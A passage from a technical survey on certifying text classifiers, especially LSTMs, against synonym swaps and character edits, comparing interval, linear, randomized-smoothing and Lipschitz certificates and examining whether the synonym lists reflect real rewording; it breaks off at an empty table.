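Part of the reason is that POPQORN started from a much larger set of embeddings. It accepts only a ball around the original word, so the ball had to be large enough to reach the synonyms. In the earlier made-up embeddings, "movie" is (0.1, 0.8) and "film" is (0.15, 0.3), about 0.5 apart. Their box is 0.05 wide in the first coordinate, but a ball around "movie" that reaches "film" is 1.0 wide. ARC training makes the network robust over the box but does not protect it over the rest of the ball.

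POPQORN's program also crashed on some of the examples, so its percentages may be too low. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether linear bounds would prove less than intervals on the ARC-trained network if both started from the same box.

The difference in speed is much clearer. ARC took 0.17 seconds per example and POPQORN took 12.7 minutes, about 4,500 times as long. Training computes a bound for every example in every epoch, so at POPQORN's speed a single pass through 7,000 sentences would take about two months.

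### Training on linear bounds

In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) made linear bounds fast enough for training. Their software derives the bounds automatically for almost any network, much as standard libraries derive gradients. During training, it uses intervals to find the range of each intermediate quantity, and these ranges determine the lines and planes. A single backward pass then expresses the final bound as a linear function of the embeddings.

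Their second saving is *loss fusion*. Let $m_k$ be the correct class's margin over the rival class $k$. The usual loss is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-m_k}\Big).$$

Earlier methods found a lower bound for every margin and put these bounds into the loss formula. The linear calculation then requires more computation as the number of classes grows, which made it impractical for an image dataset with 200 classes. Loss fusion treats the sum inside the logarithm as the network's output and bounds it directly.

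Fusion can also give a tighter bound. Suppose an attacker controls a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the margins over two rivals are $x$ and $1 - x$. Each margin can fall to zero, so the separate bounds give a loss of at most $\log 3$, or 1.10, even though the margins can't both be zero at once. Fusion replaces the two exponentials with straight lines, $1 - 0.632x$ and $0.368 + 0.632x$, whose sum is always 1.368. The loss is then at most $\log 2.368$, or 0.86, which is the true worst case. A classifier with two labels has only one rival class, so it gains much less from fusion.

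On images, training with fusion took three to five times as long as ordinary training, compared with two to three times for plain intervals.

A linear bound also makes it easy to limit the number of synonym swaps, because each word contributes separately to the total. Let $v_i(w)$ be the contribution of the word $w$ at position $i$, $x_i$ the original word and $B_i$ its substitutes. Xu and colleagues compute the lowest total $g_{i,j}$ for the first $i$ words with $j$ swaps:

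$$g_{i,j} = \min\Big(g_{i-1,j} + v_i(x_i),\;\; g_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w \in B_i} v_i(w)\Big).$$

Each word is either kept or swapped for its most damaging substitute. Suppose the bound for "a moving film" is 1.5 without swaps, the worst substitute for "moving" lowers it by 0.5, and the worst substitute for "film" lowers it by 0.2. The bound is then 1.0 with one swap and 0.8 with two. Because the contributions add up, sorting the drops and taking the largest would give the same answer. ARC's table also counts edits, but it has to carry LSTM states from one entry to the next.

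Xu and colleagues tested LSTMs on SST2 with up to six swaps. The figures are percentages, and those after ± are standard deviations over five training runs. "Linear" means training with intervals and the backward pass.

| Training | Clean | Certified, 1 swap | Certified, 6 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intervals, for 1 swap | 81.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Linear, for 1 swap | 81.3 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
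| Intervals, for 6 swaps | 79.8 ± 1.1 | 76.2 ± 1.7 | 76.2 ± 1.7 |
| Linear, for 6 swaps | 79.4 ± 1.5 | 76.6 ± 1.4 | 76.6 ± 1.4 |

For LSTMs trained against six swaps, the linear method's lead over plain intervals was 0.4 points, much smaller than the variation between runs, although Xu and colleagues describe the linear method as better. Interval bounds ignore the limit on swaps, so the two interval rows probably come from the same training method. Their certified accuracies still differ by two points, which also suggests how large the variation is. For a transformer, the lead was 0.8 points and the runs varied much less.

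Tighter bounds could have raised certified accuracy only slightly here. The interval-trained LSTMs classified 79.8% of the unaltered sentences correctly, and interval bounds certified 76.2%, so even a perfect verifier could have added at most 3.6 points for the same networks. A larger gain would require training a different network.

The ordinary LSTM had much more room for improvement, but the fully linear methods certified none of its sentences. Linear bounds aren't always tighter than intervals, because a plane drawn over a very wide range may be loose, and backsubstitution carries the plane's error into everything that depends on it. POPQORN certified 28% of examples for its ordinary LSTM, but it used a different network and perturbation set, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

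### Why a looser bound can train a better network

On images, the backward pass gave a clearer benefit. For a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, it reduced the share of images without a correct and proved answer from 69.6% to 66.6%. But this method still uses intervals for most of its calculations. Training with linear or other tighter relaxations throughout has often given lower certified accuracy than training with plain intervals.

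In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022), Jovanović and colleagues attributed this puzzle to two properties of the training loss, one of which is continuity. Suppose the input $z$ to a ReLU ranges from −1 to $u$. A common linear method uses $y = 0$ as its lower line when $u$ is below 1 and $y = z$ when $u$ is above 1. As training moves $u$ past 1, the lower bound on the output drops from 0 to −1, though the true minimum is 0 throughout. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump. The interval bound stays at 0, and interval bounds in general change continuously with the weights.

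The other property is sensitivity, or how sharply the bound responds to small changes in the weights. A tighter relaxation may give a more accurate loss at the current weights but a less reliable direction for updating them. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives the same explanation, attributing the success of the loosest relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity.

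Balauca and colleagues (2024) accepted this diagnosis and tried to repair the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out the jumps. With this smoothing, tight relaxations beat existing methods in many of their comparisons on the same network architectures. If that result holds up, the advantage of intervals comes partly from the way we optimise and could disappear with a better optimiser.

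Mao and colleagues (2024) looked instead at what interval training does to the network. Their analysis starts from two weighted sums in a row, with no activation function in between. If the inputs have radius $r$, the true radius of the output and the interval radius are

$$|W_2 W_1|\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad |W_2|\,|W_1|\,r.$$

Suppose two hidden values are $x$ and $0.5x$, where $x$ has radius $r$. If the output is their difference, its true radius is $0.5r$, but intervals give $1.5r$. If the output is their sum, the true radius and the interval radius are both $1.5r$. Intervals are exact when the paths from an input to an output never cancel, and training on interval bounds pushes the weights towards less cancellation. This would explain why loose bounds become tight during training, and also why accuracy suffers, since a network that avoids cancellation can represent fewer functions.

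Both explanations come from image classifiers without recurrence, and no one appears to have tested either on LSTMs. The explanation about jumps may apply less directly, because $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ lack the ReLU's sharp corner. But a method that chooses its planes case by case can still switch suddenly between planes, and Prover's planes also depend on random samples. The explanation about cancellation fits the earlier example of a rotating recurrent matrix, where the true set of states kept its size while the box grew at every step.

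### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Newer methods for images still use intervals but rely on them less. SABR, from 2023, uses an attack to find a damaging image within the permitted changes, then runs the interval calculation on a small box around that image instead of the full box. The intervals stay much narrower, but the small box may miss the worst image, so the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

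MTL-IBP mixes the two losses directly. If $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the image that the attack found and $\overline{L}$ is the interval bound, it minimises

$$\alpha\,\overline{L} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

In the earlier example of "a moving film", a successful search gave a loss of 0.91 and the interval bound was 1.31, so the mixed loss is 1.01 when α is 0.25. A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the class margins before computing the loss.

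Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that earlier comparisons between such methods were misleading. Papers had usually reported one setting per method, often tuned by hand, although every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 tuning trials per benchmark for each of four methods: plain intervals, CROWN-IBP (which combines interval and linear bounds), SABR and MTL-IBP. They then compared the settings for which neither accuracy could rise without the other falling.

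SABR and MTL-IBP performed best when the changes to the images were small. With larger changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the four methods performed similarly, so years of refinement had added little. In that setting, plain intervals and CROWN-IBP were best for users who cared more about clean accuracy. The researchers had followed common practice and tuned every method on the test images. Every method did worse when they tuned on held-out training images instead, so published accuracies for certified image classifiers are probably too high.

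They also found that plain interval training works better when it moves gradually from the ordinary loss to the bound. Jia and colleagues saw no such benefit for their LSTM on IMDB, but they tried only four schedules. No one has tuned an LSTM as thoroughly as Kaulen and colleagues tuned their image networks.

De Palma also tries to recover some of the accuracy lost in certified training. He trains a teacher network with adversarial training, then trains a second network of the same design to be certifiable and to imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter its last layer. If the student's $j$-th feature lies in $[\underline{h}_j, \overline{h}_j]$ over all permitted changes and the teacher's value on the original image is $t_j$, the worst possible mismatch is at most

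$$\sum_j \max\left\{(\underline{h}_j - t_j)^2,\; (\overline{h}_j - t_j)^2\right\}.$$

For a student interval of [0.1, 0.5] and a teacher value of 0.2, the term is 0.09, which comes from the upper end. His main method applies this formula to narrower intervals, made by mixing the bounds with the student's features on an attacked image. De Palma reports that imitation significantly improved the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy for ReLU image classifiers, and that the students had far higher certified accuracy than their teachers.

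An LSTM trained with ASCC would be a natural choice of teacher for text. No published work seems to have used one this way, or to have trained LSTMs on text with SABR or MTL-IBP. The closest experiments on text are those with A3T and the mixed versions of ARC.

Networks trained with mixed losses also often need a much stronger verifier afterwards. Kaulen and colleagues allowed theirs up to 1,000 seconds for each proof, and checking the MTL-IBP networks on one benchmark took 1,311 hours in total. In 2025, Shi, Jin and colleagues extended a verifier of this kind to the products inside LSTMs, but recurrent verifiers have mostly been tested on short sequences, and an IMDB review can have hundreds of words. After plain interval training, a fast interval calculation is enough for the final certificate.

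### What a network can do if intervals must certify it

Even if training pushes networks towards weights that suit intervals, such networks can in principle still represent the functions we need. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds, on every box in the region, are within that tolerance of the function's true range. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues later extended the result to other activation functions, including $\sigma$ and $\tanh$.

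The proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from many small bumps. A bump has no effect outside its small area, and the network caps the total within each slice. The interval error therefore can't build up across slices, but the network may need to be enormous.

Intervals can't always give exact bounds, however. Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is some true robustness claim about those points that intervals can't prove. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which fixes the function and the tolerance first and then finds a suitable network. The 2021 result fixes the network first and then finds a claim that intervals can't prove for it. Later work found that some simple convex functions of one variable have no ReLU network with exact interval bounds.

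We can learn little from these theorems about how accurate a certified LSTM could be. They prove that suitable networks exist, but not that gradient descent can find them or that they would be small enough to be practical. The constructions also allow each layer to have its own weights, whereas an LSTM uses the same weights for every word.

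## Do randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds give better guarantees?

Interval and linear bounds both track a set of inputs through the network, so they need a sound rule for every operation. Randomized smoothing needs no such rules because it uses only the network's outputs on randomly altered texts. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, so one number can bound the effect of every edit of a given size.

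### A vote among altered copies

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many copies of a review, replaces words at random in each, runs the network on every copy and returns the answer with the most votes. Each word $w$ has a set $P_w$ of equally likely replacements. These sets are separate from the attacker's lists of synonyms and hold up to 100 words each by default.

Let $g(x, c)$ be the probability that the network gives the answer $c$ on a random copy of the text $x$. If an attacker swaps "film" for "movie", the copies draw on a different replacement set. But the two sets overlap, and the network gives the same answer to any copy that both texts can produce. Ye and colleagues measure the smallest overlap between a word's set and that of any permitted substitute:

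$$o_w = \min_{w' \in A(w)} \frac{|P_w \cap P_{w'}|}{|P_w|}.$$

Here $A(w)$ is the attacker's list for $w$, and the sets for a word and its synonyms must have the same size. An attacker who may change $R$ words does most harm by choosing those with the smallest overlaps, $o_{(1)}, \dots, o_{(R)}$. The share of copies that only one of the two texts can produce is then at most

$$q = 1 - \prod_{r=1}^{R} o_{(r)}.$$

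No answer's probability can change by more than $q$. In the worst case the right answer $y$ loses $q$ and a rival gains $q$, so the vote withstands every permitted edit if

$$g(x, y) - \max_{c \neq y} g(x, c) - 2q > 0.$$

We can't compute these probabilities exactly, but we can estimate them from $n$ random copies. To allow for bad luck in the sample, Ye and colleagues subtract a further

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta) + \log C}{2n}},$$

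where $C$ is the number of classes and $\delta$ is the accepted risk. They use 5,000 copies and a risk of 1%, which gives a correction of 0.046 for two classes. If a text does not meet the condition, the test still issues a certificate with a probability of at most 1%.

In the review "a moving film", the permitted substitutes are again "touching" and "movie". Suppose the replacement sets for "moving" and "touching" share 90 of their 100 words, and those for "film" and "movie" share 95. If both words can be swapped, $q$ is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145. If the network classifies 4,600 of the 5,000 copies as positive, the estimated margin is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84. Subtracting $2q$ = 0.29 for the swaps and 0.046 for sampling error leaves 0.504, which is above zero, so the certificate holds. It would hold with as few as 3,341 copies classified as positive.

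The bound weakens quickly as the number of swaps grows. If every word has an overlap of 0.95, twenty swaps give a $q$ of 0.64 and a loss of 1.28, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified. At this overlap, the limit is twelve swaps. Yet Ye and colleagues certify long IMDB reviews in which the attacker may change every word.

They can do so because of how they build the replacement sets. They group words that a chain of synonyms connects, and a word's set contains its 100 nearest neighbours within the group. If a group has fewer than 100 words, they all share one set, so their overlap is 1 and only swaps in larger groups weaken the bound. The cap of 100 helps to keep "good" apart from "bad", which a single embedding for each group would merge. When Ye and colleagues raised the cap to 1,000, the clean accuracy of a convolutional network fell from 88.1% to 67.5%. When they lowered it to 20,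 clean accuracy hardly changed, but certified accuracy fell from 81.2% to 65.6%.

That 81.2% compares with 79.7% for Jia and colleagues' interval training and 78.7% for Huang and colleagues'. The lead is not much larger than the sampling error for 1,250 reviews. It was much clearer on Amazon reviews with five labels, where smoothing reached 24.9% and the two interval methods reached 14.0% and 12.4%. Smoothing also works with BERT, a large pretrained model for which intervals become too loose to use, and certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews with that model.

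### SAFER and ARC on the same LSTM

Zhang and colleagues applied both certificates to bidirectional LSTMs on IMDB, using SAFER's synonym lists. The figures are percentages of reviews certified.

| Certificate and limit | Network trained with data augmentation | Network trained with ARC |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, 1 swap | 0.2 | 82.0 |
| ARC, 2 swaps | 0.1 | 79.6 |
| SAFER, 1 swap | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| SAFER, 2 swaps | 89.7 | 86.7 |

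On the ARC-trained network with two swaps, SAFER certifies 86.7% of the reviews and ARC certifies 79.6%. SAFER does even better on the network that had no certified training. This evidence gives anyone who plans to rely on the vote little reason to train with intervals.

But the two certificates describe different classifiers. ARC proves that the network itself classifies every permitted version of a review correctly. SAFER certifies the vote, and the network alone may misclassify an altered review that the vote gets right, so a designer has to use the vote for every prediction to benefit from the certificate. SAFER's certificate also concerns the true probabilities, whereas a working system estimates them from a fresh sample each time. In the example above, the attacker can reduce the positive share only to 0.775, so another vote of 5,000 copies would almost certainly give the same answer.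 If the certificate had only just held, a fresh sample could more easily change the answer.

SAFER's claim is also statistical, with a 1% risk of error. That risk should account for less than one point of the 7.1-point gap, because at most 1% of the reviews that fail the condition should receive a certificate by chance. Most of the gap must come from the different classifier and the different way of bounding it.

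SAFER also needs far more computation than ARC. With a limit of two synonyms, ARC needs at most five interval steps per word, or about as much computation as ten ordinary readings of the text. SAFER's usual 5,000 copies take about 500 times as much. ARC also covers insertions and deletions, which SAFER does not. The smoothing certificates based on random deletions mentioned earlier do cover changes of length, but they are statistical, like SAFER's.

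### CISS: intervals first, then noise

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduces CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing), which uses intervals for the first part of the network and smoothing for the rest. A small convolutional network converts the text to a vector, and the interval rules give a box around that vector that covers all permitted substitutions. CISS then adds random Gaussian noise to the vector many times, passes each noisy version through a second convolutional network and BERT, and takes a vote.

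For Gaussian noise, a known theorem says how far the vector can move without changing the result of the vote. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\underline{p}$ a lower bound on the winner's share, which must exceed one half. The safe distance is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certificate holds if the farthest corner of the box is no more than $R$ away. Suppose the vector has three coordinates, and the box extends 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 from it. The farthest corner is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44} = 1.3$ away. With $\sigma = 1$, a share of 92% gives a safe distance of 1.41, which is enough, while a share of 90% gives 1.28, which is not.

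Training adds a penalty unless the safe distance exceeds the distance to the corner by at least 1. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the encoder's box or by adjusting the later layers to make the vote more decisive.

Zhao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB, compared with 69.20% for SAFER with BERT and 68.60% for a convolutional network with interval training. On Yelp, their method reached 90.58%, SAFER 80.63% and the convolutional network 83.81%. They set no limit on the number of swaps, drew 30,000 noisy vectors for each certificate and required 99.9% confidence. Part of their lead over interval training comes from using BERT, which is much larger than the convolutional network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certificate.

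The same experiment suggests that SAFER's results depend heavily on the word lists. SAFER had certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews for BERT with its own lists, but here it certified only 69.20% with those of Jia and colleagues. The stricter confidence level and a different implementation may account for part of the drop. Zhao and colleagues attribute SAFER's difficulty to replacement sets that connect many unrelated words, which forces the vote to ignore real differences in meaning.

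The experiments do not include a recurrent network. An interval-bounded LSTM could in principle serve as the encoder, but its bounds would have to stay tight over the whole review.

### Dividing the margin by the rate of change

A function is *Lipschitz* if its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For a text classifier, let the margin $m$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, and suppose one edit can never change $m$ by more than $G$. Then $k$ edits can lower the margin by at most $kG$, so they cannot change a correct prediction if $kG$ is less than $m$. For example, if a review has $m = 2.6$ and $G = 1$, no two edits can change its predicted class. We get $m$ from one ordinary run of the network, and $G$ depends only on the weights.

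*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) applies this idea to typing errors. The *Levenshtein distance* between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. "Film" is at distance 1 from "flm" and distance 2 from "flim".

After the first layer, the network works with vectors instead of characters, so the LipsLev method needs a similar distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds the vector's length to this distance, and replacing a vector adds the distance between the old vector and the new one. An inserted character therefore counts as one change, even though it shifts every later character.

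The network has a single convolutional layer that reads characters, adds up the results over the whole text and computes a weighted sum for each class. For the correct class $y$ and a rival $c$, the rate is at most

$$G = \lVert w_y - w_c \rVert_r \;\cdot\; \sum_{i=1}^{s} \lVert K_i \rVert_p \;\cdot\; M(E).$$

The last factor, $M(E)$, is the larger of two values, the greatest length of any character's embedding and the greatest distance between two embeddings. It limits how much one edit changes the input to the convolution. Each character appears in $s$ windows, so the middle factor adds up the sizes of the convolution's $s$ weight matrices $K_i$. The first factor measures the difference between the final weights of the two classes. The value of $p$ determines how to measure length, and $r$ follows from $1/p + 1/r = 1$. During training, LipsLev divides each layer by its own factor, which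 keeps the overall rate at or below 1.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried three values of $p$. The table gives percentages for the value with the highest LipsLev accuracy at distance 1. "Robust" comes from checking every string at that distance, and the last column is the accuracy under the Charmer attack. The results cover 1,000 test texts, except for Fake-News, which has only 50.

| Dataset | Clean | Robust, distance 1 | Intervals, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 2 | Attack, distance 2 |
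|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 | 46.47 |
| SST2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 | 26.11 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 | 79.33 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 5.90 | 59.77 |

LipsLev proves more answers robust than the interval method does on AG News, and about half as many on IMDB. At edit distance 2 it proves few except on Fake-News. The interval method here runs every altered string through the convolution before computing bounds, so it takes slightly longer than checking the network's answer for each string directly. The networks were also trained for small Lipschitz constants and not for narrow intervals, so the table doesn't show what interval training could achieve against these edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues considered such training impractical because one SST2 sentence can have 33,742 strings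 at distance 1. Earlier experiments by Huang and colleagues only replaced characters with neighbouring keys, which gave at most 206 strings.

LipsLev took 0.0047 seconds on an IMDB review, compared with 130 seconds for enumeration and 138 for interval bounds. The paper claims a speed-up of four to seven orders of magnitude, but the times in its table correspond to about three to five.

For the same kind of network, holding the rate at 1 lowered clean accuracy on held-out SST2 sentences from 86–89% to 63–67%. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 55.7%. Long texts were easier to certify than short ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The design may also contribute, because the network adds up its results over the text, so the margin can grow with length while the rate per edit stays the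 same.

### A Lipschitz bound for recurrent networks

LipsLev multiplies the rates of separate layers. A recurrent network has one layer for every word, so errors in the product can build up over a long text. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) bounds all the steps together. It writes out a simple recurrent network as a chain of $N$ layers with shared weights. The slope of $\tanh$ lies between 0 and 1, which limits how a difference between two inputs can pass through each step. Semidefinite programming, a method of optimising over matrices, then finds the smallest rate $L$ that follows from these limits.

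Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested the method on 100 networks that predicted water levels in three simulated tanks. For one time step, the proved rate was less than 1% higher than the highest rate a gradient search found. For long sequences of up to 100 steps, it was about 30% higher. Some of that 30% may be because the search missed the worst case, although they think this unlikely.

For synonyms, we would multiply such a rate by the distance the embeddings can move. "Movie" and "film" are about 0.5 apart in the earlier made-up embeddings. Two swaps of that size move the whole input by $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or about 0.71. If the rate for the margin is 1.2, the margin can fall by at most 0.85. This kind of bound is also much tighter than intervals for the rotating recurrent matrix from earlier, because rotation doesn't change the distance between two vectors.

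Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained their networks so that the recurrent matrix shrinks every difference between hidden states. If it shrinks differences by at least a tenth at each step, at most about 12% of a change remains after twenty steps. That may suit water tanks, where old inflows soon stop mattering, but a film review can state its verdict in the first sentence, which the network would then need to remember. The method is also harder to apply to an LSTM, which multiplies gates by memories, because a limit on the slope of $\tanh$ does not limit how much a product of two changing quantities can change. The method also compares inputs position by position, so a deleted word would count as a change to every word after it.

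| Certificate | Networks tested | Changes covered | Computation per text | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs, Tree-LSTMs | Word substitutions, insertions and deletions, up to set limits | About 10 ordinary runs for two synonyms, more for other edits | Proof about the network |
| SAFER | Convolutional networks, BERT, bidirectional LSTMs | Word substitutions | 5,000 runs | 99% confidence, about a vote |
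| CISS | Convolutional encoder followed by BERT | Word substitutions | One interval calculation and about 30,000 noisy runs | 99.9% confidence, about a vote |
| LipsLev | Convolutional networks with one layer | Any character insertions, deletions and replacements, up to a set distance | One run | Proof about the network |
| Hamelbeck and Schiffer | Simple recurrent networks, on water-tank data | Numerical changes to the inputs and the starting state | One run, after an optimisation for each sequence length | Proof about the network |

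## Does a certificate over a synonym list say anything about real text?

A certificate against synonym swaps covers only the swaps on a list. A program builds that list from word vectors, so some of its "synonyms" are wrong, and the list misses most of the ways a person might reword a text.

### How a program picks the synonyms

Jia and colleagues adapted their lists from Alzantot and colleagues, who introduced the genetic attack in 2018. Ordinary word vectors place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, which can make "bad" a near neighbour of "good". The lists therefore use *counter-fitted* vectors, which keep antonyms apart. A word's substitutes are its eight nearest neighbours in this space, excluding any beyond a distance limit. The classifier uses a different set of vectors.

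A language model, which estimates how probable a passage is, then removes swaps that don't fit the context. Jia and colleagues take the word with six words on either side and keep a swap only if

$$\log P(\text{altered passage}) \;\ge\; \log P(\text{original passage}) - 5.$$

This test is lenient because the altered passage may be up to $e^5$ (about 148) times less probable than the original. It also checks each swap with the rest of the passage unaltered, so two swaps that each pass can make no sense together.

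The original attack worked out the permitted swaps from the text as already altered, and it could replace the same word repeatedly. "Film" might become "picture" and then "photograph". Jia and colleagues prevent this drift by fixing all the lists from the original text and allowing one swap per word, which also gives the certificate a definite set of texts to cover.

They apply the language model only at test time. During training, the network must be robust to every neighbour in every context, so it can't come to depend on which neighbours a particular language model rejects.

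### Swaps that change the meaning

Jia and colleagues print some of the altered reviews that fooled their ordinarily trained convolutional network. Many of the swaps are reasonable, such as "finest" for "best", but others are not:

| Original | Altered |
|---|---|
| bad cliched writing | wicked corny writing |
| shot on a small budget | murdered on a tiny budget |
| You have to see this movie | You have to admire this movie |
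| the play's ancient curse | the toy's old curse |
| how the did it | how the am it |

Most of these errors come from words with several senses. "Murdered" is close to one sense of "shot", but each word has a single list for all its senses. The last example probably passed the language model because the reviewer had mistyped "they" as "the". The original was already improbable, and the test rejects an altered version only if it is much less probable than the original.

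A certificate remains valid even if the synonym list contains bad entries, because a network that gives the right answer on every version of a review, including the absurd ones, also gives it on every sensible version. Bad entries do reduce accuracy. Training has to make the network treat "shot" and "murdered" alike wherever either appears, although the difference might matter in a review of a crime film. And if a swap turns a negative review into a positive one, a network that correctly changes its answer fails certification.

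Whether a swap is harmless also depends on the task. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence entails another, the task in SNLI, though it would rarely change the verdict of a film review.

### What human readers make of the swaps

Alzantot and colleagues reported that people found the texts altered by their genetic attack similar to the originals and gave them the same labels. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that readers may call two long texts similar just because few words differ. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The genetic attack scored 2.70 on IMDB reviews. TextFooler, which considers 50 neighbours per word rather than the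 genetic attack's eight, scored 3.28. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 32% of the genetic attack's texts and 50% of TextFooler's.

The score of 2.70 probably underrates the lists of Jia and colleagues, because the version Morris and colleagues tested allowed repeated swaps. An attack also searches for swaps that change the classifier's answer, and these may be worse than a typical entry on the list.

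In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues had crowd workers judge individual word swaps, shown with a short piece of the surrounding text. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps were rated above "somewhat agree" on average for preserving the meaning. For PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, the figure was 21% when workers saw only the two words and 13% when they saw the context; the words were often related, but in a sense that didn't fit the text.

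From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimated how many successful attacks contain only valid swaps. If each swap is valid with probability $p$, independently of the others, an attack with $i$ swaps is valid with probability $p^i$. If $p$ is 24%, about 6% of attacks with two swaps are valid, and about 1% of those with three. Across four attack methods, they concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

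The same arithmetic applies to a certificate that lets every word change. Suppose 90% of the swaps on a much better list were valid. A version of a review with fifty swaps would then have only a 0.5% chance of every swap being valid, so nearly all of the 10³¹ versions of a typical IMDB review would contain at least one bad swap. With at most two swaps, as in some of the ARC experiments, the chance that every swap is valid is at least 81%. Limiting the number of edits therefore keeps the perturbation set closer to real English, as well as preserving clean accuracy.

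*Double Perturbation* (2021) describes a test in which annotators judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. Their answer stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences and for 71% of the altered sentences that the researchers had searched out as vulnerable. The test is more lenient than asking whether the meaning survived, but it suits a sentiment certificate, which needs only the label to stay the same. A label that changes 15% of the time is still a poor basis for a guarantee, unless much of that 15% is ordinary disagreement between annotators.

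A stricter list would help. Morris and colleagues found that people agreed the meaning had survived only when the swapped words' vectors were required to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point the same way), compared with TextFooler's limit of 0.5. But no limit cleanly separates good swaps from bad ones. Hauser and colleagues note that a limit of 0.9 rejects many swaps that their workers accepted, and *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that similarity filters do not necessarily remove invalid swaps.

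### Chains of neighbours

Giving all interchangeable words one embedding would put "good" and "bad" in the same group of 19,122 words, even though the counter-fitted vectors keep those two apart. They might be linked through "decent", "mediocre" and "poor", with each word on the next one's synonym list.

Only 25,611 words in the vocabulary have any neighbours, and three quarters of them belong to this one giant group.

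Boxes avoid the merger because the box for "good" has to contain only the neighbours of "good", not the neighbours of those neighbours. But chains of substitutions still limit what can be certified. Suppose "a decent film" is a permitted version of "a good film". A network certified on both must give them the same label, and the same holds for every later link in the chain. A classifier that calls "a good film" positive and "a bad film" negative must therefore fail the certificate somewhere along the chain between them, however it was trained. This may do little harm in practice, because long reviews with many clues are seldom at the point where the label changes.

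### Words without substitutes

Certified training encourages a model to rely on words that have no substitutes. A score such as "4/10" at the end of a review is probably one example. If a classifier used only that score, rather than words such as "dull" and "gripping", no synonym swap could affect it, and every correct answer would be certified. Jia and colleagues accept this as a legitimate way to reach a high certified accuracy, but not as a sound approach to robustness in general. A real attacker can delete or change the score.

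Deleting the words outside the vocabulary of the lists closed this loophole only in part, because many words inside it have no substitutes either.

Dong and colleagues' classifier with shared embeddings suggests how much those words might contribute. It was right on 71.3% of IMDB reviews. If their lists merged words as those of Jia and colleagues do, the classifier could not distinguish "good" from "bad", so most of its evidence must have come from words outside the giant group. Networks with certified training may well use sentiment words, but their certified accuracies alone don't show it. Measuring certified accuracy again after deleting every word without substitutes from the test reviews would give a better idea.

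### Balls around embeddings

Many verifiers don't use a word list. According to Casadio and colleagues, POPQORN, Cert-RNN and several verifiers for transformers instead certify a ball or cube around each embedding, which allows every number in the embedding to change by a small amount. This kind of region suits images better than text.

In the made-up embeddings from earlier, "movie" is at (0.1, 0.8) and "film" is at (0.15, 0.3). We can add "dull" at (0.4, 0.6). If each coordinate of "movie" can change by up to 0.05, the resulting cube contains no other word, so the certificate covers only the original text. The cube reaches "film" only when the limit rises to 0.5, and by then it also contains "dull". The smallest box containing "movie" and "film" leaves out "dull".

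Casadio and colleagues measured this problem on whole sentences. A pretrained model turned each sentence into a vector, and a small non-recurrent network classified the vector. One dataset contained questions about whether the user was talking to a robot, and the other contained medical queries. The researchers generated thousands of reworded sentences by adding typos, deleting or reordering words and, for the medical queries, paraphrasing with a language model, then counted how many had vectors inside the regions they were trying to verify. The table gives percentages for an ordinarily trained network and one verifier.

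| Region around each sentence | Robot: rewordings inside | Robot: regions verified | Medical: rewordings inside | Medical: regions verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
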